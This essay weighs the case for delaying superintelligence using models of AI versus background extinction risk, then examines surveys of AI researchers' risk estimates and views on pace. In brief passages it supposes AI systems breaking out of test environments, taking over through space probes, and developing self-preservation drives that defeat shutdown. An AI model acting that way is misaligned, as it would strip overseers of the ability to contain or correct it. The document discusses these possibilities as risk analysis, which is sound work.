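| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| AI that is not aligned | 1 in 10 |

One in 10,000 per century is one in a million a year. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites a consistent estimate from the geological and fossil record, which puts the natural risk of extinction below one in 870,000 a year.

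Ord's estimates for the human-made dangers other than AI combine to about 9% per century, or 0.09% a year. That is close to the first worked example, in which delay has to remove only about one percentage point of AI risk in ten years. His one-in-ten estimate for AI also includes the possibility that nobody builds such an AI this century. The risk *given* that it is built, which is *p*, would be higher, and that makes delay easier to justify.

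The argument's weak point is the 9% estimate. More than half of it comes from dangers that Ord could not foresee or grouped as "other", and nearly all the rest comes from engineered pandemics. Someone who thinks he exaggerated these risks has less reason to favor faster AI.

### How long to wait, and what to do meanwhile

The break-even condition compares arrival now with arrival on one later date. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, looked for the best date. In one of his examples, the background risk is 0.1% a year and the AI risk falls by a tenth of its value each year. When the AI risk is 10%, another year of work lowers it by one percentage point, ten times that year's background risk. When the AI risk has fallen to about 1%, another year lowers it by only a tenth of a point, and the background risk cancels the gain. The best time to stop waiting is therefore when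 the AI risk reaches about 1%, which would take about 22 years starting from 10%.

Binder warned that sharing safety research might raise the total risk. A government that fears destruction in a war faces a higher background risk than humanity as a whole does, so it will accept a more dangerous AI. If it puts its own risk at 1% a year, then by the same calculation it would deploy once the AI risk fell to about 9%. A new safety technique that cut the AI risk from 15% to 5% could therefore persuade that government to deploy, although humanity would do better to wait.

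All these calculations assume that delay does nothing except give researchers time. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might continue in secret, in military projects or the least cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while nobody trains large models, so AI abilities would jump suddenly when the pause ended. A pause might also never end, and one that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to accept another later.

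Delay could also let a less careful lab take the lead. Suppose a cautious lab could cut the risk from 10% to 5% by waiting, but there is a one-in-four chance that a reckless rival would then finish first with a system that carries a 30% risk. Waiting would raise the overall risk from 10% to about 11% (0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 30%), even without counting the background risk.

Ten years of delay also would not guarantee ten years of useful research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how a lab might use its computing power better during a rapid advance that takes 18 months at full speed. At the start, half the computing power goes to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. Moving some from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of a permanent loss of control from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% in a more dangerous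 scenario, without delaying any new capability. These figures follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. But if a lab can lower *p* without waiting, supporters of speed should want that as much as anyone, because it weakens the case for delay.

Gan also distinguishes the danger that builds up each month a powerful model is in use from the danger that comes with each increase in ability. Slowing research gives safety knowledge time to accumulate, but it also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous. A delay that begins before such models exist avoids this added exposure.

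### When a rival faces the same choice

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, models the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game between two players who face the same choice. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1 and does expected damage *r* to both players. Here *r* is the size of the damage relative to that benefit, not a probability.

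Suppose first that the damage adds up, so that two processes are twice as dangerous as one. If *r* is 1/4, each player gains by starting whatever the other does, and both are better off than if neither had started. If *r* is 3/4, each still gains by starting, but each loses 1/2 when both start, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If *r* is 3/2, starting harms a player more than it helps, even when the rival holds back, so neither should start.

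However, self-improvement may either always end in disaster or never do so, with nobody knowing which. In that case, a second process adds no danger. With *r* at 3/2, both players do best if neither starts, but if one has started, the other may as well start too and collect the benefit. Conitzer compares them to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other is no safer for not lighting any.

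Under this second assumption, no value of *r* produces a prisoner's dilemma. If *r* is below 1, both players gain when both start, and if it is above 1, they are in an assurance game, as the labs may be. The familiar excuse that a rival will do it anyway fits an assurance game best. Conitzer suggests that players end up in the bad outcome out of habit, because pushing ahead used to be harmless.

He doubts that anyone knows *r*. At a meeting in October 2026, he joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. The suggestions ranged from repairing software flaws to making sure that the AI didn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the participants had quite different events in mind. This is also a problem for the break-even model, because people who disagree about what would happen are unlikely to agree on *p*.

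### Whether standing still is safe

The break-even model keeps background risk constant until AI arrives. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner let background risk change as technology advances. Their main case concerns *state risk*, the danger of living at a given level of technology, such as one at which many people can engineer a virus but few can stop it. Suppose a society needs 50 years to get through such a period and faces a 0.2% risk each year, for a total risk of about 10%. If every technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 5%.

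Technological progress may raise the yearly risk of extinction before lowering it. Faster progress would then bring the most dangerous years sooner, but it would also shorten that period. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspected that this argument for faster progress fails if the peak risk is high enough. In this model the argument still holds, because people have to pass through the peak at some point, however high it is. If they permanently stopped progress before the peak, even a small constant risk would eventually kill everyone. Someone who cared mainly about the next few centuries could still reasonably prefer to stop there.

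Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect people to give up more consumption for safety as they grow richer, because they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose by dying. Risk would rise and then fall, as some kinds of pollution have done. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

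This is a good argument against halting progress in general, but a much weaker one for hurrying superintelligence, for a reason the two economists discuss themselves. Some danger is *transition risk*, which comes from developing a new technology rather than living with it. Speed doesn't change the total transition risk if each step carries a fixed risk, but it raises the total if taking the steps quickly makes each one more dangerous. In that case, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate is finite, though still above zero as long as any state risk remains. The one-time risk *p* is a transition risk, and the lab researchers who call for pacing believe speed increases it.

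Their result also assumes that all technologies speed up together. In one of their examples, a dangerous technology accelerates while the tools and policies that contain it improve at their old pace, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Someone who thinks AI's abilities are advancing faster than alignment is describing something similar. The benefit of wealth also depends on governments responding sensibly to danger. The authors accept that a bad enough policy failure would reverse their conclusion.

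### How much risk prosperity is worth

The economist Charles Jones asked how large a chance of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth and longer lives. His models include no extinction risk from other causes, so only a better life can justify the risk from AI. The figures below come from his 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, which was later published as a journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

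In Jones's first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. He calls his risk figures "completely made up". Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. The best policy in the model is to keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the lives at stake are then worth more than the extra growth. The threshold of ten is the growth rate divided by the risk.

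How long people should use the AI depends on how much extra consumption improves their welfare as they get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, they should use the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold but carries a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If welfare instead approaches a ceiling, as many economists assume, they should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. At a yearly risk of 2%, they should stop at once on either assumption, because the growth rate is then only five times the risk.

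His second model has a single risk at the start, like *p*. With a moderate version of the ceiling, society should accept a risk of at most 4.9% in return for 10% growth. Even infinite wealth raises that limit only to 7.1%, because nobody can enjoy more than the ceiling allows. But if AI brings 10% growth and also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the limit rises to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

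So the case for accepting large risks depends much more on medical gains than on economic ones. But in the second model, society must take the AI now or never have it. Accepting a 29% risk now may be better than never having AI, but much worse than having the same AI ten years later with a 5% risk. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work can lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added pauses to the model. In the results from code he corrected in August 2025, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

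### When deaths from ageing count

Nick Bostrom takes the medical argument furthest. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching it at once would then raise life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *p* is the risk of extinction. This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the risk would have to be below 33%.

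The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. Bostrom's more useful models include the option of waiting while the technology becomes safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is more than nine years. At 1%, the best choice is to launch immediately. A long delay is justified only if safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

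Bostrom's figure of eight months relies on simplifying an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. Far fewer people would therefore die during a short delay than his formula implies. With a death rate of 1%, which allows for some aging of the population, the same formula gives a best delay of more than eight years. If the risk is 1%, the advice is still to launch at once.

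Bostrom's advice about *when* to pause is more robust. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a dangerous system to study, then slow down after they solve the easy problems. In his examples, the best pause at that stage usually lasts between a few months and a few years. He recommends moving quickly towards the capability, then being ready to wait before deploying it. The plan needs somebody who can stop at the right moment, but Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart. It also assumes that a system is safe to study before deployment, which is doubtful if AI can break out of a test environment.

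### Present people and future generations

Bostrom's calculation takes what philosophers call a *person-affecting* view, counting only people who are already alive. On an *impersonal* view, future people count as well, and extinction is much worse than eight billion deaths because it also prevents every later life. In a note that opens the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he left the impersonal analysis for future work that might never get done. A reply beneath the paper on LessWrong, apparently his own, adds that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. In 2003 he had shown that, on the impersonal view, even a very long delay can be worth it if it lowers existential risk.

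The break-even point differs greatly between these views. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people, or 7.6% of everyone alive, would die during a ten-year delay. Suppose a safe superintelligence would have saved them all, and building it now carries a 10% risk of extinction. The delay would then have to cut that risk to about 3% to save more of the people alive today than die during it. It would only have to cut the risk to 9.1% to improve humanity's chance of survival, assuming a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year.

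The person-affecting view treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones's models do the same, and he observes that many people would reject the comparison. Most people also care what happens after their own death. Bostrom replies that a wish to protect grandchildren favours delay and a wish to save parents favours speed, and that the two may roughly cancel out. But nothing comparable offsets a wish for humanity to continue. The mathematician Olle Häggström went further and called support for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*).

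The impersonal view can also lead to the uncomfortable conclusion that everyone now alive should give up the chance of a cure in return for a tiny improvement in the prospects of people who don't yet exist. The old and the sick would lose the most, because they have less time than a healthy 20-year-old to wait for a safer launch. Bostrom argues that a policy which gives priority to the worst-off should therefore favour an earlier launch.

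Concern for future generations can also favour taking more risk. When Jones gave them more weight, the acceptable risk fell from about 7% to 3% if AI brought only wealth, but rose from 30% to 91% if it also halved the death rate, because future people would live longer too. The second result again assumes a choice between AI now and never. If a delay of a few years would make AI safer, nearly all future generations would still get the longer lives, so concern for them would be a reason to wait.

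### Disputes of fact and disputes of value

The widest factual disagreement is about *p*. If Ng's estimate of one in ten million is right, natural hazards alone would add a hundred times more risk over a ten-year delay than the delay could remove. Hubinger's estimate is at least a million times higher than Ng's. If the risk is 10% and a ten-year delay would halve it, background risk would have to exceed 0.5% a year for delay to be a mistake, about six times what Ord's estimates imply. People who accept the 10% risk and the halving can therefore be pessimistic about pandemics and nuclear war and still favour delay.

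They may not accept that a delay would halve the risk. Bostrom's list of failed pauses and Conitzer's candle-lighting neighbours are reasons to doubt it, and a person who shares the alarm about AI may oppose a particular pause on these grounds. A short, inspected slowdown could settle some of this by showing whether rivals comply and whether safety research speeds up.

No experiment will show how much future generations matter, how much weight the dying deserve, or how large a gamble a richer life is worth. Two people might agree that AI now carries a 10% risk of human extinction, that ten years of work would cut the risk to 5%, and that a safe AI would end disease. The one who wants humanity to last should favour the delay, but the one who wants as many people alive today as possible to survive should oppose it.

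## What surveys of AI researchers show

Surveys of AI researchers can test the view Andrew Ng cited, that a "large, quiet majority" of the field does not fear extinction. Several research groups have run such surveys since 2016, and their results seem to conflict. In the best-known survey, the typical AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something about as bad. In a larger survey, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI.

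### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest-running series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, explains the methods in the group's *FAQ*. The group invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022, 738 authors from two conferences took part, about 17% of those invited. In October 2023, the group widened the pool to five conferences and a journal and wrote to about 20,000 authors. Of those whose email addresses worked, 2,778 replied, or 15%.

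The group ran the survey again in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but they had not appeared by early December 2026. The most recent published answers therefore date from 2023, the year GPT-4 was released, before AI agents could do a day's work on their own.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 results. Nearly all respondents answered two kinds of question about catastrophe. The first kind told them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second kind asked directly for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent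 and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent received one of three versions of this question at random.

| Outcome in the 2023 question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | about 2,700 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
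| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Depending on the question's wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of a disaster such as human extinction. Every wording also counted disasters that people could survive, so none of these figures estimates the risk of extinction alone.

The 2022 answers were similar. Respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome a median probability of 5% and a mean of 14%, and 48% of them gave it at least a 10% chance. The median answers to the direct questions were 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for a failure of control, but only about 150 people answered each. The median for the "extremely bad" outcome had also been 5% in 2016, so it stayed the same over seven years in which AI went from mastering the board game Go to passing law exams.

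In 2023, 68.3% of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to the "extremely bad" outcome, so about a third of all respondents were hopeful on balance but seriously worried. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Demis Hassabis, who fears AI and also expects it to cure diseases, holds a view that is fairly common in his field.

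### Why the mean is three times the median

Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. The median, or middle of the ordered list, is 5%, because the fifth and sixth answers are both 5%. The mean, or total divided by ten, is 16.2%, which is also the real mean for the most general of the direct questions.

In this example, the two most worried researchers account for 120 of the 162 points. If the one at 70% moved to 99%, the mean would rise to 19.1% and the median would stay at 5%. Only three of the ten gave an answer above the mean, so "researchers see a 16% chance of disaster" describes the group poorly. Reporting only the median would leave out that two of the ten think disaster is at least as likely as not.

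The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is more useful to someone who has to make a decision and has no idea which researcher to believe, because it is the risk that person would face if each researcher's estimate were equally likely to be correct.

The choice between the two figures matters less to the decision about delay than the gap between them suggests, because safety research has to remove roughly one percentage point of risk in either case. In the earlier break-even example, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay improves humanity's chance of survival if it brings a 5% risk from AI below about 4%, or a 16.2% risk below about 15.4%. The required reduction is about a fifth of the smaller risk but only a twentieth of the larger one.

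### How much the wording matters

Two answers in the table are inconsistent. A failure to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of the ways together, but respondents gave it a median probability twice as high, and a higher mean. Different people answered the two versions of the question, so chance might explain the gap in a single survey, but the 2022 survey produced the same two medians. A more likely explanation is that a disaster with a named cause is easier to imagine, and people tend to judge what they can easily imagine to be more probable.

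The answers about the next hundred years are also odd, though not inconsistent. Their mean was 14.4%, compared with 16.2% with no time limit, so on average respondents placed nearly nine-tenths of the risk within a century. That would make sense if they expect superhuman AI in the next few decades and think the danger will be greatest when it arrives, or if many of them gave little thought to the date.

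Wording had a far larger effect on forecasts of when AI would outperform people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For other respondents, who were asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they are almost 70 years apart. The forecasts also depended on whether respondents had to name a year or a probability. The combined forecast put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away among those asked for the year, and 34 years away among those asked for probabilities for fixed years.

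The median answer about catastrophe is fairly stable compared with the spread among individual experts. A change of wording moved the median from 5% to 10%, a factor of two, whereas individual experts differ by a factor of a million. A reader can reasonably conclude that the typical answer in 2023 was a few per cent, but the difference between 5% and 10% does not mean much.

The typical answer may not have been a good forecast. Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents were experts in AI, not in forecasting, and on mathematics they expected much slower progress than has occurred. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of being able to prove theorems worthy of the top journals within 22 years. For solving long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward, they gave 27 years. AI was proving publishable theorems by 2026,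 and that November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

A forecast that gives a 50% chance of success within 27 years allows some chance of success within three, so this one result does not prove the forecast wrong. Even if the respondents misjudged the speed of AI, they did not necessarily underestimate its danger. But they expected slower progress when they answered, and some of them would surely answer differently now.

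### Whether the questions suggest the answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them "are asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher accepts.

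That assumption can make a large difference. A researcher who gives such machines a 40% chance of ever existing, and sees a 5% risk of catastrophe if they do, would put the overall risk at only 2% (0.4 × 5%). But only the question with five outcomes includes the assumption, and the medians for the three direct questions are no lower. Dietterich's complaint about the assumption is fair, but it does not explain the 5% figure.

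His broader complaint is harder to answer. Asking how likely AI is to cause human extinction presents extinction as something a sensible person might expect, and a respondent may feel that answering zero is closed-minded. Someone who has never thought in small probabilities might write 5% to mean "very unlikely". If that person believes the chance is one in 10,000, the answer is 500 times too high.

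AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents had answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. It also tested the questions in advance on people who explained aloud how they understood them. Its main defence is that four questions got similar answers. But all four mention extinction, so their agreement can't show whether mentioning it biases the answers. A better test would ask two random groups the same question and give only one of them a scale that includes one in a thousand and one in a million.

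Grace also defends asking researchers for their guesses. Even rough guesses are enough to disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction. Governments choosing between speeding up a technology and regulating it are relying on somebody's guess anyway, so she would rather they knew the guesses of a large, fairly well-informed group. She doesn't claim that the figures are reliable forecasts, but the surveys work well for this limited purpose. More than a third of respondents gave a chance of 10% or more on every version of the question, and careless use of small numbers is unlikely to explain all of these answers.

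### The people who did not reply

About 85% of the researchers invited in 2023 did not take part, and if their views differ from those of the people who did, the results could be badly wrong. Suppose only 30% of a field wants AI development to slow down, but these people are keener to answer a survey. If 15% of them respond and only 5% of everyone else does, the overall response rate is 8% and 56% of the answers favour a slowdown, even though everyone answered truthfully.

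AI Impacts took several steps to avoid surveying mainly people with strong feelings about AI. Its invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It also offered about $50 a person and sent many reminders, to attract people with weaker feelings about the subject. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few could have quit over the questions about extinction. Even if the 5% who left were the least worried, and another 5% who were equally unworried had skipped the final question on extinction, the median answers would still be 5%.

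Dietterich belongs to a different group, those who looked at the questions and left without answering any. They made up around 15% of the people who looked. If all of them would have answered zero, including them would lower the median to about the 41st percentile of the published answers, which is probably 5% or a little less. But most of them may have left for more ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time.

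The group also compared respondents with non-respondents. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited. Researchers with first degrees from Asia were also less likely to reply. Those who did had higher median estimates for extinction or disempowerment, so the survey would have made researchers look more worried if more of them had replied.

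The survey asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their answers are the best evidence that worried researchers did not skew the results by being more likely to take part. Only 10.3% said the subject was a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median probability given to extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

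But this check also weakens the result. If people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, the 5% may reflect little expertise. It might just be the number an educated person gives when asked about an unlikely catastrophe. Publishing a paper on computer vision is some evidence that a person understands AI, but it doesn't show that they have considered how a machine could escape control.

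### The University College London survey

In the summer of 2024, five researchers at University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey to find out what AI researchers care about. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that AI Impacts treats respondents as experts with privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how diverse and uncertain their views are. They asked respondents an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

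The survey team collected 43,325 papers on AI and related subjects from an online archive and invited 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors, chosen at random. The pool was broader than AI Impacts' because it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involves AI, and 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

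The UCL team states a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who *started* the survey.

| Stage of the UCL survey | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

AI Impacts compares its own response rate of 15% with 4% for the UCL survey. This is a little unfair to UCL, because the 4% leaves out about a fifth of the completed surveys, which the UCL team discarded. Counting everyone who reached the end of each survey, the rates are about 14% and 5%. The UCL team also offered no payment and, unlike AI Impacts, did not compare respondents with non-respondents. Its sample is larger, but that does not make it more representative, because additional replies do not correct for bias in who responds.

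Of the 3,718 people who gave a written answer, only 3% named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). On a separate question, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks are greater. In an official survey of the British public the year before, the figures were 57% and 28%.

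The 3% is weaker evidence than O'Donovan and colleagues suggest. They describe it as a corrective to the emphasis that AI safety research places on long-term dangers, and as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal technology". But the UCL question ranks a person's worries, whereas AI Impacts asks how probable extinction is. If a hundred researchers all saw a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 90% chance that it will fill elections with misinformation, all hundred might name misinformation as their greatest worry. A survey like UCL's would then find that 0% put extinction first, while one like AI Impacts' would find a median estimate of 5%.

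UCL's results show that many AI researchers can care about a harm even if few name it as their greatest worry. When respondents could tick any number of harms from a list, the use of people's data without consent was among the three most popular choices. Yet only 4.0% named privacy as their *greatest* worry, hardly more than named existential risk. Almost every worry got a small share because respondents could name only one and there were around fifty categories.

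The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0%. The team's example for it is a worry about making high-stakes decisions with AI that may not be aligned with human interests. Some people in that category may fear the same disasters as those who wrote about existential risk, but even if all of them do, the total is only about 7%.

AI Impacts' respondents held the same mixture of views. In 2023, more than half said that six possible problems with AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, including false information, authoritarian control of populations and worse inequality. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment. The 87% figure is also consistent with concern about extinction, because someone who gives AI a 90% chance of making life far better and a 10% chance of ending it can sincerely answer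 that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Still, the two surveys' results are slightly hard to reconcile. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, more than any war or pandemic has caused. A researcher who took that figure literally and ranked dangers by expected deaths would have trouble finding a greater one. Perhaps most people worry instead about what is likely and close. Some researchers who answer 5% may also not believe it in the way they believe that a deepfake could swing an election. I suspect both explanations are true, but neither survey can separate them.

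In a third survey, Bao and colleagues, whose work O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how large they thought AI's risks and benefits were, rather than asking for a forecast or a ranking. The response rate was 8%. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive, 9.5% were sceptical, and most of the rest had no clear pattern, so the results show no quiet majority who think AI is harmless.

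### What researchers want to happen to the pace

It is better to ask people directly whether they want AI to slow down, because their estimates of the probability of disaster do not show this. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. UCL asked whether companies and governments should develop AI as quickly as possible, and Tech Brew (2025) reported the result.

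In 2025 a panel set up by the AAAI published a survey of 475 people that included questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% preferred to aim for AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% gave priority to pursuing AGI directly. The panel also asked whether researchers should halt work on AGI until people can fully control it.

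The newest survey is the least well documented. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The survey's organiser, sample, response rate and exact wording are unknown.

| Survey | Question about pace | Result |
|---|---|---|
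| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Which rate of progress would make you most optimistic for humanity? | 35% slower, 27% current speed, 38% faster |
| UCL, summer 2024 | Develop AI as quickly as possible? | about 40% against, 29% in favour |
| AAAI panel, published 2025 | Halt AGI research until people can fully control it? | 70% against |
| Unknown, reported November 2026 | Unknown | more than half for slowing or stopping frontier development |

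One person could belong to the larger group in each of the last three rows without changing their mind, so the apparent shift from an evenly divided field in 2023 to one that favors slowing down in 2026 may not reflect a change in opinion. Someone who would like AI to develop somewhat more slowly will oppose developing it as quickly as possible, oppose a complete halt, and support "slowing or stopping" it. Many of the lab employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" seem to hold roughly this position.

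The AAAI result also needs care, because 76% of the panel's respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People who believe this will see little need to halt the research, even if they think AGI itself would be dangerous. Any respondents who have since changed their minds about how far current methods can go may also have changed their minds about a halt. The panel's sample was also the smallest of the four whose size is known, although individual versions of AI Impacts' questions had fewer respondents.

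The security incidents and public warnings of the summer and autumn of 2026 could plausibly have changed researchers' opinions, but they would also have made worried researchers more eager to answer a survey. With a response rate of 8%, as in the example above, a 30% minority of researchers could then become a majority of respondents. Without the response rate, readers cannot tell how much of the reported majority comes from changed opinions rather than a change in who replied.

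The wording could matter as much. "Would you support slowing frontier AI if every major lab and country did the same?" would probably attract far more support than "Should your country slow down alone?", because the first removes the most common objection to a slowdown. "Slowing or stopping" may also combine people who want a few months of extra testing with people who want a permanent ban. The November figure is a reason to repeat AI Impacts' 2023 question with the same wording and kind of sample, but it can't replace the result of doing so.

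## How opinion differs between groups of experts

The AI Impacts median of 5% comes from a broad mix of published AI researchers. Other studies have surveyed narrower groups, such as safety specialists, lab employees, professional forecasters and defence officials. Their typical estimates of the chance of an AI disaster this century range from about 0.1% to 25%. The spread comes partly from real disagreement and partly from how the organisers chose participants and worded the questions.

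### Tools and agents

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the beliefs behind experts' estimates of AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Field describes two outlooks. People who see AI as a *controllable tool* tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that operators can always switch them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Marc Andreessen's comparison of AI with a toaster is a clear example of this view. People who see AI as an *uncontrollable agent* expect advanced systems to develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and they want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Average ratings differ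 by profession.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
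| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers differ most from the other groups on whether people could turn off an advanced AI and whether people overstate the risks. They differ little on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself, although that belief is supposed to distinguish the agent outlook. The typical academic or engineer in the sample partly accepts that it will, but is much less sure than a safety researcher that this would stop people from turning it off.

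Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field did the study. Probably only seven of them rated the statements, because every average in their column is a multiple of one seventh. If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's average would have risen by more than half a point.

It is also doubtful that experts fall into two camps. Field drew a line connecting any two beliefs with a correlation of at least 0.25 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and saw two clusters of beliefs. The clusters are evidence that certain beliefs go together, but they would look much the same if people were spread evenly between the two extremes. Many respondents do hold views in between. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them,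 so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### Does low concern come from unfamiliarity?

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Respondents rated their knowledge of several of its ideas, including *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Most respondents (63%) knew the term only by name or not at all. Those who knew it better were less likely to believe that operators can always turn AI off (a correlation of −0.30) or that the risks are overstated (−0.23). The corresponding correlations for *scalable oversight*, the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors, were −0.25 and −0.21.

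These links are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that goes along with the other, so knowledge of instrumental convergence accounts for 9% of the variation in views about the off switch and 5% of the variation in views on whether risk is overstated. The correlation is weaker still for the alignment problem, the best-known of the ideas, at about −0.1. Knowledge of any of these terms was almost unrelated to whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

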